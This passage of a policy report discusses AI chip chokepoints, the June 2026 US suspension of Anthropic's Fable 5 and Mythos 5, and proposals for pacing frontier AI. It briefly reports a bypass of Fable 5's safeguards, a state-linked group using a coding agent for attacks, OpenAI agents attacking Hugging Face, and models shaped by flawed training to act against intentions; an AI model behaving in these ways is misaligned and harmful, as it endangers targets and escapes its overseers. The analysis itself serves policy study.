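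Taiwan's economy grew by more than 8% in 2025, its fastest rate since 2010, largely because of exports of AI chips and servers. Much of TSMC's profit goes abroad, though, because foreign investors own most of its shares.

TSMC gives Taiwan enormous potential leverage over the United States, because American data centres would soon run short of new processors if the company stopped shipping them. But Taiwan can hardly threaten to do this while it relies on American weapons to deter China. The United States has already stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and the company also needs machines from ASML, which require Dutch export licences. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, and every advanced factory it opens there will make the United States a little less dependent on Taiwan.

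Taiwan's lead in chips also strains its electricity supply, because new factories add to demand on a grid with little spare capacity. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. In October 2024 it raised industrial electricity prices by an average of 12.5%, mainly because of years of expensive fuel, which had left the state power company with heavy losses, rather than AI demand.

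The Netherlands has the strongest position of the five, because nobody else can make what ASML makes. It can block other countries more easily than it can get what it wants from them. The Dutch government has refused to license machines for China, but it would find it much harder to refuse them to TSMC or Intel, whose orders ASML needs. The US government also has a legal basis for restricting ASML's most advanced machines, because ASML makes their light source in San Diego, and the MATCH Act would extend US control to servicing older machines.

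ASML's success has also led to public spending at home. In 2024, when the company was considering expanding abroad, the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport, training and the electricity grid around Eindhoven, where ASML is based. That is a large sum for one region, but only about a quarter of ASML's profit for one year.

South Korea's leverage comes from the memory shortage. But the country shares the market with the American company Micron, so it has less control over memory than the Netherlands has over lithography. Prices will also fall if producers build too much capacity, as they often have.

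South Korean companies need American permission to keep their factories in China up to date. Samsung and SK Hynix had standing approval to send American equipment to those factories until 2025, when Washington replaced it with approvals that last a year. South Korea has used its position partly to buy computing capacity. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 processors to the South Korean government and companies including Samsung and Hyundai. The country will be able to run models at home, and to some extent train them, so it is not relying on memory chips alone.

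### Countries with power and money

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have cheap energy, large state investment funds and governments that can approve a site quickly. In May 2025, the Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, more than 16 times as much as Colossus 1. G42, an Emirati technology company, is building the first gigawatt for OpenAI and its partners. Also in May 2025, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched a company called Humain to build data centres and develop AI in Arabic.

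Neither country can fill these buildings with chips without a licence from the American government. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. If each chip and the equipment around it needed two kilowatts, 35,000 of them would use 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the five gigawatts planned in Abu Dhabi. Buying more would require further American licences. Without them, the Emirates could have all five gigawatts of electricity ready and still have very little AI capacity.

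The Gulf states have less bargaining power than the chip-making countries. Their electricity and capital are useful to American developers who face long waits for a grid connection at home, but Norway, Canada and Texas can offer at least some of the same things. The Gulf states' main advantage is speed, which will shrink if the American grid catches up. They could put pressure on Washington by buying Huawei's chips instead, but Huawei can't yet make enough for China, and they might lose their American licences.

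A data centre also employs few people once it is built, and when a foreign company owns the chips and the model, most of the profit leaves the country. Taiwan and the Netherlands have thousands of specialised engineers and suppliers who would be very hard to move. The Gulf states get rent, some technical experience and perhaps a share of the computing capacity for their own use. If Ding is right, that computing capacity could be worth the most, but only if local companies and ministries learn to use it.

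Hosting data centres can also raise electricity bills, and the clearest evidence comes from the United States. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available when demand is high. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of the 2025–26 auction, bringing it to $14.7 billion. Households and businesses pay most of that through their bills. Gulf governments set electricity prices, so they could protect households from an increase, but the state would then bear the cost itself or burn gas it could have exported.

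## What a country risks by relying on another country's models

A country that sells chips, machines or electricity but trains no frontier model usually has to rent one from a foreign company. That company's government can end the arrangement, and in June 2026 the United States did so in one evening.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Any exception would need a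 licence. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The deadline was 90 minutes, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Customers who used the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services also lost access, and some businesses had to stop in the middle of a task. Even the US National Security Agency, which had been testing Mythos, lost access, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*. Anthropic's older models kept working.

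The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the method made the model usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws that the method exposed as minor and already known. Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, later ran its own tests and found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If its findings were right, the order denied foreign defenders an ability that attackers could get elsewhere.

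Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its foreign partners, so some people abroad who wanted it for defence had to wait longer than ordinary users of Fable 5.

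By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about misuse, staff and compute for joint research, and help in drafting a common industry standard. None of these commitments gives foreign customers notice before another withdrawal. In the 26 June letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again.

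### A weak legal basis that still worked

Lutnick relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law lets his department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department notify a single company by letter that it needs a licence, if the company's products might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had often used such letters to block chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used one to restrict every foreigner.

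It had also never treated using a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the new position is hard to defend. Within the United States, the rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its parameters.

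The government could reply that a rival can use a model's answers to train a similar model. But the same rules do not count handing over a finished computer program as this kind of export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he suggests that some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build a cyber weapon.

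These doubts did little to help customers. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, after the models had been off for eleven days. Anthropic obeyed the order at once and negotiated instead of going to court. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in January would extend export controls to remote access, which could give the next order a firmer legal basis. A foreign government would be unwise to count on American courts to protect its access to American models.

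### Cyber defence on someone else's terms

Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence. They cite a 2025 campaign in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. They also cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that, over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it, at a cost of about £65 for a full attempt.

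Defenders can use the same abilities. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers knew about. Google had it repaired before the attackers could exploit it.

An export order restricts defenders more than attackers. A hospital or a power company will obey it, while a spy can open an account under a false name or download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. A country could therefore lose its best defensive tools while attackers can still use models that are nearly the best for offense.

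This is a good argument about the future, but Woodward and Rogoyski call the danger "prospective rather than immediate". Most successful break-ins still depend on basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords. They think a poorer country almost certainly gains more protection today by fixing those than by training a model. Much defensive work, such as reading system logs, doesn't need a frontier model. People who search important software for unknown flaws have the most to lose, because that is a task at which the best models are far ahead.

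### What a country can run for itself

Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of states could realistically avoid this dependence by training their own frontier models. They expect a single large training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and a cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3–5 billion. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI programme, draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A country would also need the kind of experience that the leading laboratories have built up over years, which it cannot simply buy.

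Running a finished model is much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could build secure computing for its government and critical services for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million, and a team to test models would cost tens of millions a year.

They recommend several layers of protection:

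- agreements with the United States or China that promise published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies
- domestic data centres for the most sensitive work, which small countries could share with their neighbours
- at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, and an open-weight model in reserve
- trained staff and sound basic security.

The reserve model is the only part of this arrangement that no foreign government can switch off, but it works only if the country keeps its own copy of the parameters, has enough chips to run them, and practises switching over. A hospital that uses an open-weight model through a foreign website could lose it as suddenly as Fable 5.

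This insurance has limits. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors to run Kimi K3. At Colossus 1's 1.4 kilowatts per processor, a 5-megawatt site like Isambard-AI could run about 55 copies. That might be enough for a government's most sensitive work, but probably not for a whole economy. The fallback would also be weakest in the area that most worries Woodward and Rogoyski. Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks, and Moonshot deliberately reduced that ability in its successor.

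The supply of new open-weight models could also end. Beijing already reviews models before public release, and Compliance Week notes that small additions to those rules would let Beijing control which models leave the country. In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A country can keep the models it has already downloaded, but they would become less useful as attackers obtained better ones.

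### Whether chips or power give protection

Hardware gives a country direct protection if it can run its own reserve model. But having chips isn't enough, as a mathematical model by two Accenture researchers shows. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and score a country from 0 to 1 on data, compute, models and norms, the last of which covers local languages and values. Control over models depends partly on spending on models and partly on

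θ × D × C

where D is the data score, C is the compute score and θ measures how much the two reinforce each other. A country that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25θ from this term. One with a compute score of 0.9 and a data score of 0.1 gets only 0.09θ. Nobody has measured θ, but the formula makes a reasonable point about countries that fill data centres with chips before they have the data and skills to use them.

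Hosting American models at home gives a country less protection than it seems to. The June order applied to Anthropic as the supplier, wherever its customers or their data centres were. The United Arab Emirates had accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get American backing for its Abu Dhabi campus, but Lutnick's original order made no exception for any country. Money and cheap power can attract data centres, but there is little sign that they can secure a promise of uninterrupted access to models.

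A country that controls a chokepoint has more to bargain with. The Dutch government, for example, could threaten to stop licensing ASML's machines unless Dutch hospitals and banks kept their access to American models. But chip factories already have their machines, and each chip takes up to six months to make. American data centres might not be affected for most of a year, while the United States could withdraw a model the same day. Refusing to service existing machines would have a faster effect, but it would first harm ASML and its customers in Taiwan and South Korea. The US government could then retaliate against ASML's American operations.

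Using a chokepoint also weakens it. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed how states can use a central position in a network to coerce others. Countries that feel threatened look for alternatives. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to build Galileo and China to build BeiDou. If the Netherlands cut off lithography machines to win a dispute over AI models, the United States would have a similar reason to pay for a competitor to ASML.

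A chokepoint is therefore more useful in a negotiation before any crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski want buyers of American AI export packages to use strengths such as ASML and TSMC to obtain enforceable guarantees of continued access. They do not explain the hardest part, which is how a small country would enforce a guarantee against an American national security order. Accounts of the June episode describe protests by European politicians but no threat to withhold machines, chips or memory.

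### Losing a model and losing chips

Losing access to a model does most of its damage at once, whereas an embargo on new chips does little at first because the existing chips keep working. The table shows how much of its planned AI work a country would lose in each case, assuming that its computing capacity would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent worldwide sales, and that a reserve model can do 70% of the work.

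| Time since the cut-off | Work lost without the foreign model | Work lost without new chips |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 30% | 0% |
| 18 days | 30% | 4% |
| 5 months | 30% | 32% |
| 1 year | 30% | 60% |
| 2 years | 30% | 84% |

An 18-day chip embargo would have been a minor nuisance, and later deliveries could have made up for it. After about five months, a chip embargo becomes worse than losing access to another country's models, and chip factories are harder to replace than models, which a country can download.

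The 70% figure is invented, and it depends on the country having already installed its reserve model and on open-weight models keeping pace with the frontier. Without a reserve model, the country would lose all of this work on the first day. Even with one, the 30% it loses could include the most important tasks, such as finding flaws in a banking system. A country might reduce the harm from a chip embargo by renting computing power abroad, but it would then depend on another foreign supplier.

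Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, suggest scoring a country separately on compute and models. The compute score is the share of its available compute that it controls, and the model score is the share of the frontier models available to it that are its own. A country that controls 80% of its compute but has only three foreign frontier models available would score 0.8 on compute and 0 on models. They compare this to air power, where a country that buys fighter jets but can't build them always depends on a foreign partner.

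The comparison to military planes fits open-weight models better than rented ones. An air force that loses its supplier keeps the planes it has, though it gets no newer ones, while a country that loses access to a rented model has no copy to keep using. Clancy and Naugle's scores don't distinguish between the two cases, because they count both an open-weight model from China and a rented one from America as foreign.

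### What governments did next

The US government made closer supervision of new models more routine but did not write clear rules for withdrawing them. Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump had created a voluntary scheme that let developers give officials up to 30 days to examine a new model before its release. On 26 June OpenAI agreed to a government request to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Fable order and were not legally required to. Rasser (2026) concluded in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Washington still had no standard way to assess such risks and respond in proportion.

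Europe's first response was mostly political. The French president warned that governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes calls for AI sovereignty from politicians as different as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. Britain was already expanding public computing and funding domestic AI companies before June. A group of British firms planned to release a national open-weight model in late 2026.

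Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe a rapid move to other suppliers. China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free from the risk of export controls. They call these releases responses to Washington. The advertising may have been a response, but large models take more than a few days to train, so work on them must have begun before the order.

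The same caution applies to their figures from OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Low prices were driving much of this growth long before June, and OpenRouter's customers already like to switch between models. The order probably strengthened the trend, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

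### How much dependence to accept among allies

Singh and Sengupta's model also gives a rule for how much a country should rely on others. They measure openness, O, from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for full participation in international networks. Its benefits, g × ln(1 + kO), grow more slowly as openness increases, while its risks, p × O, grow steadily. If a government gives sovereignty a weight of α and its sensitivity to risk is λ, the best level of openness is

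O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

Suppose α is 0.5, g is 1, k is 4 and λp is 0.5. The best level is then 0.75. If an event like the June order convinces the government that the risk is twice as great, λp rises to 1 and the best level falls to 0.25. The numbers are invented, but they show how a single shock could greatly change a country's policy.

The formula has no term for what a country has built at home, so under it a government with a tested reserve model should choose the same openness as one without. But a reserve makes it safer to rely on foreign models, just as a backup generator makes it safer to rely on the grid. A country can respond to June's interruption by preparing for the next one while still using the best American models.

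The risk to America's allies may also be smaller than the shutdown suggested. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe, because it may have reflected a genuine security concern, even if the response was mistaken. American users lost the models too, and everyone had Fable 5 back within three weeks. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that trust between European and American cyber specialists remained strong after years of joint operations. American developers also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have good reason to oppose another shutdown.

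Critics answer that good intentions don't guarantee continued service. Lutnick's first order made no exception for allies, and his first exemptions, two weeks later, went to organisations in the United States. Dubach recalls in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* that a 2025 rule would have given ten members of the European Union unrestricted access to AI chips and capped access for the other seventeen. The Trump administration withdrew the rule partly because it insulted the countries in the lower tier, but did not replace it with another general rule, which left allies subject to case-by-case decisions. Woodward and Rogoyski add that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works.

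The critics have the better argument about the risk, but that doesn't mean every ally needs its own frontier model. Most offices could manage with a weaker model for a few weeks, though a bank or an electricity grid under attack might not. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that the United States keep access open for allied cyber agencies, critical infrastructure operators and emergency response teams even when it cuts off everyone else.

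## Whether restraint on algorithms can be agreed and checked while computing capacity grows

The separation view would let chips and power stations multiply while restraining algorithms, so it depends on a promise to hold back research. That promise is hard to check because outsiders mostly can't see algorithms, though they can see chips and power stations. A promise to keep a model available is much easier to check, since customers notice at once when the model stops working.

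### What an inspector can count

Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips there. Analysts already estimate the capacity of large data centres from satellite images, permits and power supplies without the owners' help, and a power station is at least as hard to hide. A country that exceeded a limit on chips could hand over or destroy the surplus.

An algorithm is knowledge, so a researcher can explain a training method in a message or carry it to another company from memory. No inventory will show that a copy exists. A country that breaks a limit on research also can't undo the breach, because its researchers can't unlearn what they found.

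Experiments leave traces in a data centre's records, but these can be tiny. One H100 could run the experiments in the original transformer paper in little more than a day. The largest data centre in May 2026 had the capacity of about 760,000 H100s and could in principle have done the same computing in about an eighth of a second. An inspector who accounted for all but a millionth of that site's work over a year would leave 32 seconds of its computing unexplained, enough to repeat the experiments about 240 times. Most methods now take far more computing to develop, but the 1,000 H100s that Barnett expects a typical method to need by 2028 would still be only 0.13% of such a site.

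Even an inspector who could see all of a developer's research might not know what to forbid, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more capable.

In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues would verify limits on training by tracking chips, but they need separate rules to restrict dangerous research. Arms control is a discouraging precedent for the separation view. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile launchers, which satellites could count, but they did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both went on to add thousands. Negotiators tend to limit what they can verify, but the separation view calls for limiting algorithms, which are the hardest part to verify, while computing capacity grows.

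It may still be possible to check restraint on algorithms. Frontier research involves hundreds of people, any of whom might report a violation. It also uses computing time and eventually produces better models. The main proposals of 2026 would have outsiders monitor the people, the computing time or the models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2024, Dario Amodei wanted a group of democracies to advance quickly while denying chips to their rivals. He still supports denying rivals chips, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His position is now close to the separation view.

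Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

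His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments
- democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

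Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and had begun working with such evaluators by November. This step addresses the problem of invisible algorithms, because someone who can read a company's code, question its researchers and watch a training run can learn of a new method long before it appears in a product.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, sit inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf argues that an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic and a fifth of an Anthropic salary will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop. He also thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic.

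METR's autumn investigation supports both sides. METR published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, but because of the company's redactions, a competitor or foreign government would have to take many of its findings on trust.

The difficulty is worse between rival countries. An inspector who checks research may learn the methods a company wants to protect, whereas counting chips doesn't reveal how to make them. OpenAI might accept that risk with inspectors from an American non-profit, but it would be very unlikely to accept a team appointed by the Chinese government. DeepSeek would have the same objection to a team appointed by the US government.

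Even American companies face obstacles to agreeing on restraint among themselves. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, points out that the industry has not agreed on what "paced" development means. If one major developer refused to join, almost as much risk would remain as before, and the president might be able to use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies have signed a statement calling for tools to pace automated AI development, but Singer describes the science of verification as "nascent".

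*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for American law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still considers a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable".

Another of his proposals shows how a speed limit could work. A company that trained a more capable model would wait a fixed number of days before using it for AI research. If each model normally helped finish the next in four months, a 30-day wait could stretch the cycle to five months, though the effect would probably be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. An auditor could check the wait from records of which model employees were using, without having to understand any new algorithm.

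### Asking China to cooperate while denying it chips

The September essay also urged Washington to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to act against smuggling and remote Chinese use of foreign data centres. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act as bills that Amodei now supports.

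Beijing rejected Amodei's whole plan within days. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry treated his essay as fresh evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI". The foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering". In the state-run Global Times, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

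A state newspaper gathered three researchers to make the same argument, which is poor evidence of what Chinese officials would accept in private. Singer thinks Beijing's position may well change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. But Xiang's objection is hard to dismiss, because China would be agreeing to hold back its algorithms, where it is only months behind, while the United States kept it short of chips, where it is years behind.

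The case for denying China chips anyway is that if controls keep Chinese developers well behind, American companies can slow down without losing their lead. Amodei's first two steps would then not require China's agreement. In testimony to the Senate on behalf of Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

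A country that leads in chips could also bargain with that lead. Gruetzemacher and Harter hoped to offer China a share in the benefits of American deployment capacity in return for restraint. Amodei wants to pursue coordination while "holding the line on export controls", which rules out the most obvious offer, selling China chips. Selling chips in return for inspections would be a more promising bargain, but it would shrink the lead that makes one-sided restraint safe.

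Export controls also affect how well anyone can count Chinese chips. When a Chinese company buys openly from Nvidia, Nvidia knows how many processors it shipped and to whom. Nobody keeps an honest record of smuggled chips, and records of Huawei's sales stay in China. The controls have pushed Chinese developers towards both sources. A strict embargo may therefore reduce China's computing capacity in the near term and leave future inspectors with less information about that capacity.

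Denying chips to China probably makes it easier for American companies to slow down on their own but harder for the two countries to reach an agreement. These effects come at different times, so the outcome depends largely on whether the United States would relax its controls once China was ready to accept inspections.

Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, written before the September essay, argues that a club of democracies is too narrow for risks of this size. It proposes a United Nations verification process that draws on decades of arms control and gives the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards. Under such a process, ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix could report how many machines, processors and memory stacks they had sold. Their records would contain almost no information about algorithms, so the Netherlands, Taiwan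 and South Korea could do much more to verify a cap on chips than a limit on research.

### Moving computing from research to customers

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a way to slow progress in algorithms that relies on counting the hours chips spend on it. Companies would first disclose how they use their compute, then shift it away from capabilities research, meaning any work that makes AI more capable.

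A company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into categories. Work that improved both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities research, so the company could not leave it out of that category by pointing to its safety benefits. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify them. Larsen and Dean also want the company to describe a random sample of about 30 projects it had not classed as capabilities research. They recommend publishing the figures where misreporting carries a penalty, such as in financial disclosures.

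The table shows their example of a company before and after the shift.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The remaining 1–2% is work for customers that the company later uses for training.

Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to the separation view in practice. The company keeps all its chips and can buy more. It has 2.7 times as much capacity to serve customers, so it can earn money from its data centres while research slows, provided demand is strong enough. That would ease the pressure from lenders and shareholders, which is one of the main reasons to expect companies to resist limits.

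Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay runaway, AI-driven progress by about a year. They consider this "most likely insufficient" to prevent a disaster and would use the year to negotiate something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty. They also think companies could game basic audits.

Another weakness of a percentage cap is that it allows more research compute as hardware grows. Cutting research from 64% to 19% of a company's compute divides it by 3.4. If the company's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, research compute returns to its original amount after about 16 months. At fourfold annual growth, the rate Epoch AI used to illustrate how the largest developers might expand, it takes less than 11 months. Research would have grown even more without the cap, but the delay gets shorter the faster a country builds data centres.

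A fixed limit on research compute would avoid this. With 2.5-fold growth, research would fall from 19% of the company's compute to under 8% within a year. All the new chips would go to other work, so adding chips would no longer expand research on algorithms. Companies would presumably fight a fixed limit much harder, because new data centres would give them no extra compute for research.

The plan also works only in companies that let the auditors in. If only American developers delayed their models by a year, the delay would be longer than their lead over Chinese models, which recent estimates put at four to nine months. China still might not take the lead, because its developers have fewer chips and learn a good deal from American models, which would also arrive later. But a government that feared falling behind would want Chinese companies to make the same disclosures, and Chinese and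 American auditors would have to trust each other's results.

If restraint ended, companies could quickly return the compute to research, which is another form of the hardware overhang. The disclosures would at least show competitors that the shift had begun, which at present nobody outside a company could know for sure.

### Limits on how well models predict

A limit on research compute does nothing about a brilliant idea that needs very little of it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would measure the result instead. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, their error in predicting text they have not seen. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the fragment that actually comes next, the loss over N fragments is

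loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.9 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two or three equally likely fragments. At a loss of 0.7, the perplexity is about two.

Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree not to train past a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. He expects further transformative abilities when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

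This approach is appealing because a model's loss falls whether the developer uses more chips or better methods. A company could show that it had stayed within the limit without revealing its algorithms, which avoids much of the difficulty of letting rivals inspect one another's research.

Any such limit would have to come soon. OpenAI released the losses of 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Models would cross Pachocki's window in about seven weeks at the recent rate, compared with 11 months at the earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration may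 be an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the data and released Anthropic's own curve, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss.

The most important problem with a limit on loss is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. But they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have allowed all three and stopped GPT-4.5, which has a loss of about 0.876 but is less capable than o3.

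Companies could also raise a model's measured perplexity without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a developer trains a model never to produce the letter Z. The model gives every Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, yet it is almost as useful as before. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one, or be unable to say whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

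Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage. It has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. Larsen and colleagues think later training alone could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a limit on loss might not slow progress for long.

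Comparing companies is also a problem because their models divide text into fragments differently. The LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more fragments per word. If two models each have a total loss of 120 on a passage, they predict it equally well, but the loss per fragment is 0.92 for a model that divides the passage into 130 fragments and 0.67 for one that divides it into 180. An auditor could probably solve this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead and giving every company the same test text.

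Limits on models also leave researchers free to keep looking for better methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic sees this as a drawback of capping pretraining. Larsen and colleagues warn that unused methods would pile up, and that spies could steal them or employees could leak them. If a company then broke the limit, it could quickly make up most of the lost progress, especially if it had been adding chips meanwhile. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods too, which brings back the problem of checking what researchers know.

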